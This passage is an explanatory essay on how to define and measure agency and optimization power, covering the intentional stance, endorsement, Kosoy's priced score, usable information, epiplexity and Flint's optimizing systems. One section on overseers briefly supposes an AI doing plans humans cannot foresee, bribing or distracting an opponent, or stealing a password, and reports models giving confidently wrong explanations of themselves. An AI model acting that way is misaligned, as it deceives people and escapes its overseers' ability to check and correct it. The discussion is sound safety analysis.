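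Dennett's reply therefore defends the claim that the broker and the chess player have goals, but it doesn't raise the analyst's score. The Martian expected exactly what the broker did, so the order still scores 0 bits when measured against the Martian's beliefs. To get a higher score, the Martian has to compare the order with what random movements would have achieved. If the broker dialled a seven-digit number, random dialling would have reached it one time in 10 million, for a score of 23.3 bits. This score doesn't depend on how clever the Martian is, because it isn't calculated from the Martian's beliefs.

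In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only a fact about how well the intentional stance works for a given observer. Dennett tended to think less depends on the observer. He admitted that he had sometimes invited the reading that a cleverer observer would find fewer believers in the world, but said he wanted to discourage it.

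### Endorsement

Demski's 2023 essay tries to define agency from the observer's real beliefs, without imagining random moves. He begins with beliefs. Suppose two people both think a tossed coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then one of them looks at it. The other would now adopt whatever probability the first person reports, and in Demski's terms endorses that person's belief. For any statement X,

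P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p,

where P₁ gives the observer's probabilities and P₂ those of the person or system being observed.

He then extends this to choices. Let A be the available options, and let C₁ be the observer's method of choosing among them, applied to the system's goal instead of the observer's own. The observer sees the system as optimizing that goal if

C₁(A | "the system chose a") = a.

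In words, an observer trying to achieve the system's goal who learned what the system chose would choose the same thing. Demski uses a general method of choosing rather than requiring the best possible choice, so that observers with limited ability can still recognize agents.

The passenger on the way to the airport satisfies this condition. If someone told the passenger that the friend had gone left and asked for the best turn, the passenger would say left. The passenger's trust in the friend made their honest beliefs useless as a baseline for optimization power, but here that trust identifies the friend as an agent, without anyone having to forget the friend or imagine the car without a driver.

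A checkers position with only two sensible moves shows when endorsement occurs. Suppose that an analyst thinks move A is best with probability 0.6 and move B with probability 0.4, and that the program picks the better move 90 percent of the time, whichever it is. If the program plays B, the probability that B is best becomes

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86,

so the analyst switches to B. If the program were right only 55 percent of the time, the probability would be 0.45 and the analyst would stay with A. In general, if the analyst gives their first choice a probability q and the program is right with probability r, the analyst endorses the program when r is greater than q.

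An analyst who learns the solution to checkers still endorses a perfect program. The program always plays the move the analyst would choose, so learning its choice never gives the analyst a reason to choose differently. This makes endorsement an improvement on Vingean agency, which disappears once the analyst knows the solution. A program that makes occasional mistakes loses this analyst's endorsement, because the analyst would refuse to copy the mistakes.

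The condition also admits things that few people would call agents. An analyst who wanted to play perfectly would copy moves from a printed copy of the solution, and a hiker who wanted to walk north would follow a compass needle. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post had raised a similar case from physics, where the principle of least action picks out the paths that bodies follow by a quantity called the action. The commenter couldn't predict how several bodies would move under gravity, but always found that their actual paths had a smaller action than any the commenter could have suggested. Someone who wanted a path with a small action would copy the paths of the planets. Altair made a related point about mountains, which have no beliefs but which we can expect to wear down even if we don't know the chemistry of erosion.

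### A ranking that breaks down

Endorsement is yes or no, but optimization power is measured in bits, so Demski proposed comparing systems in pairs to get degrees of trust. If an observer would still copy Carol after hearing what Bob chose, but wouldn't copy Bob after hearing what Carol chose, the observer trusts Carol more. Demski expected these comparisons to be transitive, so that anyone trusted more than Carol would also be trusted more than Bob, but said he hadn't checked.

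A reader found a counterexample. The observer has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss and can hear from three advisers. The expert has seen the coin and gives the right answer 99 percent of the time. The amateur has also seen it, but is right only 75 percent of the time. The informer reports only whether the expert is wrong, saying 1 if so and 0 otherwise.

| Advisers the observer hears | What the observer does |
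|---|---|
| Expert and amateur | Copies the expert |
| Amateur and informer | Copies the amateur |
| Expert and informer | Copies the expert, but does the opposite if the informer says 1 |

When the expert and the amateur disagree, the expert is right 97 percent of the time, so the observer ranks the expert above the amateur. The observer can learn nothing about the coin from the informer's answer without also knowing the expert's, so the amateur ranks above the informer. The expert does not rank above the informer, even though the other two rankings imply that the expert should, because one time in 100 the observer rejects the expert's answer after learning the informer's.

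Therefore, no single number for each adviser can reproduce these comparisons, because if the expert's number were higher than the amateur's, and the amateur's higher than the informer's, the expert's would also have to be higher than the informer's. The reader suggested requiring that advisers not carry information about one another, but suspected that full independence was too strong. Another commenter recommended replacing endorsement with a stricter relation called total trust, under which the observer would be willing to let someone with the same basic preferences make every decision.

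### Children and weaker players

Altair objected that children are clearly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Another reader made the same point using chess. If Alice plays better than Bob, she won't copy his moves, so she won't recognize him as an agent, though Carol, a weaker player, might.

Demski replied that children often do surprise adults when pursuing their own goals, so they may meet the definition more often than Altair supposed. In other cases, Demski suggested, one can look at the child from a "smaller" perspective, using the beliefs of an observer with less time, memory or data. The ant trail example covers such observers.

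Suppose a child picks the better move 70 percent of the time in the two-move checkers position. Every observer who gives their own first choice less than a 0.7 probability of being the better move would copy the child, and no observer who is more certain would. We could therefore describe a player by how certain an observer can be and still copy them. For this child, that threshold is 0.7 whoever does the measuring, because it is the child's reliability.

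This works neatly because q puts all the observers in this example on one scale. Real observers know different things, and the example of the three advisers shows that it may not be possible to rank all sources of information in a single order. Demski's answer also loses some of the simplicity that made endorsement attractive, because the honest beliefs now belong to an imagined, less capable observer, and someone has to decide how much less capable.

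### What an overseer cannot foresee

The safety case for a human observer is that people can check a system's plans only if they can think of them or at least recognize them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI cognitively uncontainable when humans can't effectively search the options open to it, so it may do things they didn't think of. In the stronger form, people don't know all the relevant rules and might not recognize the solution even if they saw it. The article compares this to someone from the 11th century looking at plans for a modern air conditioner.

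An analyst can use the score to detect the weaker form. If overseers would have found a plan as good as the system's only once in a million attempts, the plan scores about 20 bits, a sign that their own ideas are a poor guide to what the system might do next. The stronger form is harder to score because someone who doesn't understand a plan may be unable to rank it.

The domain matters as well as the program. According to Arbital, tic-tac-toe isn't a rich domain because people can explore it completely, and in simple games that humans can play perfectly, perfect play isn't superhuman. But a real game against a person is different, because the program might distract or bribe its opponent. An analyst with the full solution to checkers can foresee everything on the board and still overlook what the program might do to the opponent.

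A program with a low score can still be dangerous. For example, a program that steals a password with a trick every overseer knows would score close to 0 bits. Arbital similarly argues that if a program is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy, it hardly matters whether we call the program intelligent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a deeper objection in a comment on jbkjr's post. People who argue that AI is risky usually claim that a system will do something new and disastrous after release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, we have evidence for that only in the situations observed so far, none of which involved human extinction. Shah thought that we would need something else to expect the prediction to hold in a situation that does, such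 as details of how the system works, trends in experimental results or an analysis of what its training tends to produce. He wrote that if agency is only the success of the stance, the risk was never really about agency.

jbkjr replied that we could require the description of the system's goals to keep working in new situations. But this would take further assumptions about the system's internal workings, and jbkjr accepted that the intentional stance alone can't make the case for risk. Shah agreed with the reply.

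His objection applies equally to the analyst's score. A surprising plan today shows that the analyst failed to foresee it, but predicting how the system will behave after release requires evidence about the system. Overseers can better use the score for the narrower purpose of judging when they can no longer rely on their own imagination.

### How much does looking inside help?

In theory, an analyst who studies a system closely enough ends up like the Martians. Recent experiments suggest that inspecting a modern AI model leaves an observer knowing much less than they do. *Pando* (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internals help an observer predict its decisions. The observers were AI agents, so the results may not carry over to people. Each agent saw 10 questions with the model's answers, sometimes with a tool's output as well, and then predicted the model's decisions on new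 inputs. The experimenters also varied whether the model explained its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all.

When the explanations were faithful, agents that relied only on questions and answers did at least as well as agents with any of the tools. Access to the internals helped only if a tool isolated the features that mattered to the decision, and most of the tools did not.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related test in which 32 participants had to tell text produced early in a model's training from text produced late, with and without hints. Some hints came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, and most of those hints improved the participants' accuracy. Some features were too subtle for people to spot in short passages. Sorting text by stage of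 training is also easier than predicting what a model will do.

More information can even make an observer's predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI observers a model's explanation of its own behaviour and asked them to predict how the model would respond to altered inputs. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. An inspection can therefore raise or lower an analyst's score, depending on how good the analyst was to begin with.

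### Judging the analyst's baseline

The analyst's score isn't stable, because it falls as the analyst learns. The same perfect move in checkers scores 4.3 bits for a beginner, 1 bit once the beginner becomes a good club player, and 0 bits once that player has the solution. The experiments suggest that the score would fall slowly for a large AI model, but that is because the tools are poor. Observers keep endorsing a perfect player as they learn, but any observer who becomes good enough stops endorsing a fallible one.

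The score is non-trivial as long as the analyst isn't perfect. With a good club player as the baseline, a perfect program scores 1 bit in the position with eight moves, and a program that blunders scores 0. But two programs that both play perfectly get the same score from the club player, and an analyst with the solution can't give any program more than 0. Endorsement shows only whether the observer would copy a system, unless someone adds a scale of weaker observers.

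The score's relevance to safety depends on whose knowledge it uses. To show whether overseers could have foreseen a plan, it must use the knowledge of the people who will oversee the system. A more expert analyst would give a lower score, which would make the system look easier to check than it is. For the same reason, the scores overseers assign should fall as they study a system, which is good news if they have learned to anticipate its plans.

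## The ant trail: an observer with limited computation

Demski suggested that an observer who finds no agency in a system can sometimes recover it by taking a simpler view. His example was the ants in his house. He already knows how they find food, so for him they have very little Vingean agency. But he can easily adopt a more naive view in which the ants find the food and how they do it doesn't matter. This view also usually takes less computation, because he can predict where the ants will end up without tracing their paths.

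Two people may know the same facts about scent trails, yet one traces every ant while the other expects the ants at the sugar. They differ only in how much they work out, so a person can take the naive view without forgetting anything. We could therefore define an observer as knowing every relevant fact but having limited computation. A commenter on Demski's essay noted that the same system can then look like an agent to an observer with little computation but not to one with plenty.

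### Information that an observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information for an observer with limited computation. Its first example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an observer with limited computation learns almost nothing from them.

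Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when the rule can also use X. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this measure is the same as Shannon's. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. Under Shannon's measure, processing a message can't increase the information it contains about anything else.

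Suppose the sugar is equally likely to be at any of 16 places in the kitchen, and an ant always reaches it. A map of the scent on the floor determines the ant's path, but working out the path takes thousands of small steps. An observer who can carry out all those steps gets 4 bits from the map, while one who can carry out only a few gets 0 bits from it but gets all 4 from learning where the sugar is.

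*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable adds to another that the observer already has. If two observers have the same scent map but only one can trace the path, the sugar's position adds 4 bits for the observer who can't trace it and nothing for the one who can. Supposing that the ants want sugar therefore helps only the observer with little computation.

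Xu and colleagues require that an observer always be able to ignore extra information, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can still be negative in a single case, when a model would have predicted better without the input.

Usable information doesn't yet give us a good baseline for optimization power. The observer who takes the naive view expects the ant to reach the sugar, so the ant's arrival scores 0 bits against those expectations. The drive to the airport scored almost nothing against the passenger's beliefs for the same reason. To get a useful score, we have to compare the ant with something that has limited computation.

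### Putting a price on a policy

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, does this in her definition of goal-directed intelligence. She measures a policy by the complexity of the simplest policy that would do at least as well.

To find the cost of a policy, write it as a machine with finitely many internal states, and let a circuit compute each step. Then find a program that prints the circuit. The cost, C, is a weighted sum of five quantities:

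- the length of the program in bits
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which stands for the time each step takes
- the memory that the circuit needs
- the logarithm of the time the program takes to print the circuit
- the memory the program needs while printing it

Together, the weights form the price vector. Kosoy suggests fixing the weight on program length at 1. She compares printing the circuit to training a system, and running the circuit to using the trained system.

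She uses logarithms of time so that searching for something counts about as much as storing it. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is n. If time has a weight of 1, a program that finds an n-bit password by trying every possibility counts about as much as one with the password written into it.

For a policy π, a goal U and prior beliefs ζ, the score is

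g = min C(π′) − C(U) − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ),

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that expects to achieve U at least as well as π does under ζ. C(U) is the cost of the goal. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed beliefs to a reference prior ζ₀ that favours environments with cheap programs. If nobody has specified the goal and beliefs, we use the pair that gives the highest score.

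Suppose that policy A takes 60 bits to describe and has a log-time of 20, which is about a million steps. A brute-force search that does equally well takes only 30 bits to describe but has a log-time of 200, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Whatever the weight on time, no other policy that does as well has a lower total than both of these. The goal and prior together add 25 bits at any weight on time, and memory use adds nothing.

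| Price of time | Cost of policy A | Cost of brute-force search | Least cost | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 230 | 80 | 55 |
| 1/2 | 70 | 130 | 70 | 45 |
| 1/10 | 62 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

If time counts as much as description length, matching A's performance takes an elaborate program, and g is 55. If time doesn't count at all, a short program can match it by trying everything, and g is 5. The two programs have the same weighted total of description length and time when the weight on time is 1/6.

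Both policies get the same score at each computation budget because they perform equally well. The amount of computation a program uses affects the score only if no other program can perform as well with less. So a chess network that plays well without searching scores the same as a search program that is equally good at winning. Their scores differed when the baseline was each program's own expectations.

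Kosoy remarks that, with the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. The outcome is now the policy itself, and each policy has weight 2⁻ᶜ in the baseline. With a time penalty of 1, policy A has weight 2⁻⁸⁰ and the brute-force search has weight 2⁻²³⁰, so their total is almost exactly 2⁻⁸⁰. If these are the only policies that do so well, optimization power is 80 bits, and subtracting 25 for the goal and prior gives g = 55. With no time penalty, the weights are 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so optimization power is about 30 bits and g is about 5.

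The match is only approximate because Yudkowsky's formula adds up the weights of all the policies that do well enough, while g uses only the one that takes the fewest bits. If eight policies take 80 bits each, their total weight is 2⁻⁷⁷, so Yudkowsky's formula gives 77 bits and g gives 80. The weights also may not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total changes every score by the same amount.

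The ants themselves may score low on Kosoy's measure at any reasonable weight on running time. Suppose that "follow the scent" takes 20 bits to describe and has a log-time of 5, and that the goal and prior together take 18 bits. If no policy that does as well has a lower total of description length and weighted log-time, g is 2 when running time is ignored and only 7 when log-time has a weight of 1. The score is low because the ants' rule takes little computation to run, even if an observer would need a lot of computation to trace what it does on a particular floor. The naive view and Kosoy's time-weighted score both limit computation, but they give different results for the ants.

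### Goals made to fit the behaviour

Kosoy's formula penalises contrived goals, such as doing exactly what A does. That goal must include a description of A's behaviour, so if A is the least complex way to produce that behaviour, the goal's complexity is about 80 bits, counting time with a weight of 1. Subtracting this from the minimum complexity of 80 leaves a score of about 0, compared with 55 for the original goal. The divergence term also penalises contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from A's usual behaviour would lead to disaster. It is infinite for beliefs that rule out something the reference prior allows.

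A reader objected that if such a goal can be compressed, the policy can be too, so the policy's shortest description could never be much longer than the goal's. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived goal, which is why that goal scores close to zero. Other goals can have much shorter descriptions than the policies that achieve them. For example, the rules of chess and the definition of checkmate fit on a page, but a fast program that plays well is far longer.

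Kosoy originally thought that a measure of this kind had to penalize computation. Without a penalty, a program could simply state the goal and prior and then search for the best policy. In the example, the brute-force program's 30 bits could consist of 25 for the goal and prior and 5 for the instruction to search, which would explain the score of 5. She later found that this argument doesn't always work, because a prior that combines every computable hypothesis can itself be uncomputable, and then no program can carry out the search exactly. She therefore also gave a version that ignores running time and counts only the length of the shortest program, which is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity.

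### Which claims have proofs

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy presents a successor called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. Like the original, it measures how well some goal and prior explain a policy, and it penalizes contrived explanations. She interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The tentative formula uses Kolmogorov complexity and ignores computation time, but she expects to replace the formula with a version that accounts for limited computation.

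Any measure based on program length depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal machine, meaning one that can run every program. Kosoy claims that changing the machine changes her score by at most a constant. The usual argument is that a translator of fixed length lets any program for one machine run on another. An older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter lacks this guarantee. It gives the highest score to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, but on some universal machines AIXI behaves stupidly. For example, it might repeat one action forever because it expects any other to lead to a bad state it can never leave.

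Kosoy made the claim for the version without a penalty on running time. With the penalty, a translator that makes every program eight times slower adds a constant 3 to each program's log-time. But a translator that squares the running time doubles the log-time, so the difference grows with the program's running time.

Kosoy also claims that raising the weights on computational resources can lower a policy's score by at most a constant, so an agent that is very intelligent under low weights remains so under high ones. She adds "(I think)" and gives no proof. In the example, g rises steadily with the weight on time, partly because the goal's complexity stays fixed. If evaluating the goal had a log-time of 30, raising the weight on time from 1 to 2 would add 30 bits to the goal's complexity and only 20 to policy A's, so the score for that goal would fall by 10. Kosoy's claim could still be true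 if another goal explained the same behaviour with less complexity, since g uses the goal that gives the highest score.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Changing the universal machine changes the score by at most a constant | Stated for the version with free time, and called easy to check for ADAM |
| Raising prices lowers the score by at most a constant | Stated tentatively, without proof |
| A random process rarely produces a policy with a high score unless the process is itself costly to describe | Conjecture |
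| A policy with a high enough score has a nearly unique goal and prior | Kosoy thinks her first formal version is false, and a related one for ADAM is false as stated; other versions remain open |
| Scores are spread closely enough that some policy falls between each pair of levels in a suitable sequence | Open problem |

A proof that high scores come with a nearly unique goal would be especially useful, because we could then infer an agent's goal from its policy. Kosoy doesn't expect this to work for every system, and notes that there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock.

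### Limits drawn from complexity classes

One could set a hard limit on computation time instead of penalizing it. Computer scientists often use polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers already measure security against attackers with limits like this.

A limit on time alone works badly for a single task of fixed size. Standard checkers has a finite number of positions, so a program could store a best move for every one in a table and look it up quickly. The baseline would then include a perfect player, and nobody could beat it. The table would be enormous, but a time limit doesn't count its length. We have to either count the program's length as well, as Kosoy does, or use tasks of increasing size.

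Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine a time limit with a charge for description. For data X and a time limit T, they find the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average surprise left after using it to predict X. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data and the remaining surprise its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random.

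The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, shows why a limited observer may need more structure than an unlimited one. An unlimited observer can predict every cell by running the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited observer would instead learn which moving objects appear on the grid and how they behave. The naive view of the ants also saves computation, since it replaces thousands of steps with a rule about where ants end up.

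They also prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost as much entropy as truly random bits and almost no epiplexity. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers conjecture that these generators exist.

Suppose a machine turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and its owner chooses a seed that makes it print a particular string. The baseline is the same machine with a random seed. If different seeds give different strings, an observer with unlimited computation knows that the string had probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the owner's choice scores 128 bits. A polynomial-time observer who must assign probabilities to strings can't do much better than treating the bits as coin flips, so on average the score is close to a million bits.

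Kosoy's measure gives a program that prints the string a value far below a million, because the program needs only the 128-bit seed, the generator's code and the time to run it. The scores differ because running the machine from a seed is easy, but recognizing which strings it can print is hard. Both observers have limited computation, so to define a baseline we must also say whether the limit applies to producing outcomes or to judging their probability.

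Even when the observer's computing time is limited, the score still depends on what the observer knows. If the polynomial-time observer is given the seed, it can run the machine and predict every bit, and the score falls from a million to 0. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about a simulator of financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated events has to discover their structure, but if the learner also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those events can fall sharply.

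### Does the price vector remove the observer?

Kosoy's score doesn't depend on what any particular person knows. Two people who agree on the goal, the prior, the universal machine and the penalties have the same definition of the score even if only one has read the program. But someone still has to choose the penalties, and that choice can change which agent scores higher.

Suppose agent B works on another task, where the goal and prior also take 25 bits to describe. B's policy takes 55 bits and has a log-time of 10. The only other competitor is a brute-force search that takes 30 bits and has a log-time of 400. If each unit of log-time counts as 1 bit, policy A scores 55 and B scores 40. If it counts as 1/10 of a bit, A scores 25 and B scores 31. The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed and nobody has learned anything new about them.

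This reversal can happen only because the agents have different tasks. If they share a goal and prior, the better agent never scores lower, and a disagreement about probabilities affects only the gap between their scores.

So the price vector removes the observer's private knowledge, but its prices still represent the observer's budget. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly calls its own version of epiplexity "inherently observer-dependent" because it varies with the computing budget and the choice of variables. A price vector is still better than a list of things to forget, because it is short and anyone can use the same one. The reason for a time price of 1 is that searching for n bits then counts about as much as storing them, but Kosoy gives no similar reason for any particular memory price.

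One way to avoid choosing a weight for computing time is to report the score at every weight. In the example, g equals 5 + 200p for a time weight p up to 1/6, and 35 + 20p above that. The slope changes where policy A begins to have a lower total than trying everything, which a single score would not show. Kosoy also suggests describing a policy by the lowest weight on one resource at which its score becomes infinite. An infinite score means that no finite program can do as well, whatever resources it uses.

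### How well the priced score works

Learning how a system works doesn't change its priced score. An engineer who can predict every move of policy A still gets 55 at a time price of 1. But in practice people can only estimate the score, because they have to find the policy with the lowest total of bits and log-time that does as well. If somebody discovers one with 50 bits and a log-time of 15, the estimate drops from 55 to 40. The true score was never more than 40, but nobody could have known that without finding this policy or another with a total at least as low. The problem is worse with Kolmogorov complexity, because a formal system can't prove, for any particular string beyond a certain size, that no shorter program prints it. Kosoy leaves the difficulty of calculating g as an open problem.

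Usable information is easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it from samples with known error bounds if the family of prediction rules isn't too complex. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. One of their methods uses the area under the curve of prediction error during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimates take too much computation to guide training directly from batch to batch. These methods measure what an observer can predict or learn, so getting optimization power from them would still require a goal and a baseline.

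The score is non-trivial if it penalizes computation. It distinguishes policies that are hard to match from ones that are easy to match, and it has no fixed upper limit. A thermostat scored above zero bits when compared with random switching, but it scores close to zero here because its rule is about as short as its goal. However, two policies that achieve a goal equally well always get the same score, even if one could do much more on a harder task.

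For safety, this score is more useful than one that is also high for thermostats, because a high value means that no short program that is quick to run would have done as well. Kosoy hopes to combine ADAM with a theory of which computations the universe is running, in order to detect agents and infer their goals. That would supply the detector that Demski found missing, but the approach is still informal and depends partly on the open problem about unique goals. A low score does not mean that a system is safe. If a single command would shut down a power station, a program that sends it can be very short and need almost no computation, so g is close to zero however much harm the command does.

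## The tidying robot: a baseline from experiment or physics

Each baseline so far came from somebody's beliefs or from the weight somebody gave to computation. Baker worried that understanding an optimizer makes its score disappear. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a defender of the measure replied by suggesting an experiment to set the baseline.

In this example, a robot tidies a room that is always either tidy or untidy. The robot's builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. The robot goes in and the room ends up tidy, so the score is −log₂(1/2,048), or 11 bits. Understanding the robot perfectly wouldn't change the score, which depends only on the builder's estimate of what would have happened without the robot. If the builder were more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score would be higher. It would be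 12 bits if the chance were 1 in 4,096.

Another commenter replied that the room without the robot exists only in the mind, and that someone who knew everything would have no relevant alternative to compare with. The defender wasn't convinced, but offered a version that doesn't require imagining anything. An experimenter prepares a messy room, puts the robot in and records the result, then prepares the room the same way and records what happens without the robot.

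### What "the same way" leaves open

The experiment replaces the builder's beliefs with frequencies that anyone can check, but supporting a high score takes many trials. If 100 trials without the robot all end with an untidy room, the usual 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance of a tidy room is about 3 percent, which supports a score of at least 5.1 bits. Supporting 11 bits takes about 6,100 trials with no tidy rooms.

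The frequencies also depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose the room becomes tidy without the robot only when a housemate is home and tidies it. The housemate is home one day in 128 and tidies on one in 16 of those days, which gives the 1 in 2,048. If the housemate is home for every trial, the room becomes tidy without the robot one time in 16, and the robot scores 4 bits. If the housemate is away for every trial, the room never becomes tidy without the robot, and the score has no upper limit.

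If physics is deterministic and an experimenter could put every atom back in place before each trial, every trial without the robot would end the same way, so the chance of a tidy room would be 0 or 1. Complete knowledge creates the same problem for the fully informed observer. The experimenter gets a baseline of 1 in 2,048 only by letting some things vary between trials.

### Remove the robot, switch it off or let it move at random

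Leaving the robot out is only one of several ways to set the baseline. A commenter in the same thread wrote that any measure of optimization has to be relative to a "counterfactual prior", which could describe the world without the optimizer or a range of things that might replace it. The commenter added that people who try to avoid choosing a prior end up making an equivalent choice while pretending it is objective.

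The choice changed the score for opening a lock, and it can also give different scores to machines that otherwise tie, as two invented robots show. A tidying robot picks up 11 toys with a gripper, puts them on a shelf and returns to its cupboard. A vacuum robot cleans the whole floor and parks under the bed. Without a robot, each job has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting done. If someone switches off the tidying robot in the middle of the carpet, the robot itself counts as clutter, so the room can't be tidy. Switching off the vacuum robot under the bed leaves the chance of a clean floor at 1 in 2,048. If the tidying robot moves at random, each toy independently has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up on the shelf. If the vacuum robot moves at random, it has a 1 in 4 chance of covering the whole floor.

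| Comparison | Tidying robot: chance of success | Score | Vacuum: chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot removed | 1/2,048 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| Robot switched off | 0 | No upper limit | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| Robot moves at random | 1/4,194,304 | 22 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The robots score the same when the baseline is removing them, but they are 20 bits apart when the baseline is random movement. Most of the vacuum's success comes from its wheels and brushes, which keep working when nothing steers them. Removing a robot therefore measures the contribution of the whole machine, and randomizing its movements measures only that of the steering. The result for the switched-off robot depends mainly on where someone parked it.

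The numbers in the table are frequencies of real events, and a careful laboratory could reproduce all of them. To that extent, the commenter who called the baseline a thing of the mind is wrong. But the experimenter still has to choose which of the three experiments to run, and can't settle that choice by running trials.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without comparing the world to one where the optimizer is missing. Flint would treat the robot, the toys and the room as a single physical system. It is an optimizing system if it tends to reach a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone pauses the program and changes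 the guess, it will still finish at 1.414. Changing a value partway through most programs would crash them, spoil the answer or have no effect.

This account distinguishes the robot from a lucky accident. An earthquake that shook all the toys onto the shelf would also score 11 bits. But if one toy had started somewhere else, the earthquake would probably have left it on the floor, while the robot would have picked it up. Flint similarly excludes bouncing billiard balls because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

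The account also handles a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan raised as a case against some definitions of optimization. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than if they could be anywhere. If each of 100 molecules would have an even chance of escaping without the cap, the cap scores 100 bits. For Flint, the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system, because its basin is no larger than its target. A molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

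Flint's approach needs no observer's expectations, but someone has to choose a measure by which the target is "small". One reader asked whether a target containing all but one of the possible states would count. For example, a ball in a valley 1,024 metres long might always come to rest in the lowest metre. If a state is a position and every metre counts equally, the target is 1/1,024 of the basin, or 10 bits. If a state also includes the ball's speed, divided into 64 equal ranges, the target is 1/65,536 of the basin, or 16 bits, even though the ball moves in the same way.

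We must also decide which disturbances count. Flint compares the ball alone with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so Flint considers the system with the robot more robust. But the robot also adds weaknesses that the ball alone lacks. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Which system is more robust therefore depends on how we weight barriers against memory faults.

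A reviewer of the essay argued that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system still in its basin is just starting from another point. That is right once the basin is fixed, but the choice of disturbances then becomes a choice about whether the state space includes barriers and corrupted memories.

Demski agreed that Flint's approach removes the need for a baseline without the agent, but was suspicious of relying on disturbances that may never happen. He also thought the approach worked better for a continuing goal, such as being president, than for one with a date, such as becoming president in 2030. Long time spans are also a problem for the approach, because every real system eventually runs out of power and falls apart. Flint suggests assuming an outside power supply or setting a time limit.

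### Comparing with every possible trajectory

Altair built a baseline from Flint's idea of studying a system through its possible paths. The method measures how far each trajectory the system could follow climbs the preference ordering, then compares the observed trajectory with the average. This doesn't require finding the robot and removing it. The average includes trajectories in which a robot tidies up, but the many others outweigh them. If most trajectories climbed as far as the observed one, it would not stand out, which Altair thought was the right result.

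Suppose each of the 11 toys is either on the floor or on the shelf, and a room is better the more toys are on the shelf. We give the same total weight to the trajectories that end in each of the 2,048 arrangements. A fully tidy room scores 11 bits and the average is about 1.1, so the robot finishes 9.9 bits above average. If each toy instead has eight possible places, one of which is the shelf, there are 2³³ arrangements and the tidy room scores 33 bits. The average is still no more than 1.44 bits, so the robot finishes more than 31 bits above average.

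The preference ordering doesn't determine which of these numbers to use. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering shows whether a trajectory is going up, but that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. Altair accepted this and thought the need for a measure over trajectories reflects what optimization is.

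This baseline is much less sensitive to knowledge than a forecast of what will happen. Altair works with deterministic systems, in which each starting state has exactly one future. Even if Laplace's predictor could calculate all of those futures, the baseline would still contain many trajectories because it covers many starting states. The score falls to zero only if someone narrows the baseline to the system's actual starting state.

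### Does a tidy room have a shorter description?

Altair also suggested an approach in the thread that doesn't need a probability distribution. An ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, which means a shorter program can print a full description of it. Altair considered this a fact about the ice, regardless of what anyone believes, and thought a system might be objectively undergoing optimization when the complexity of its state is falling. He was still working through the mathematics.

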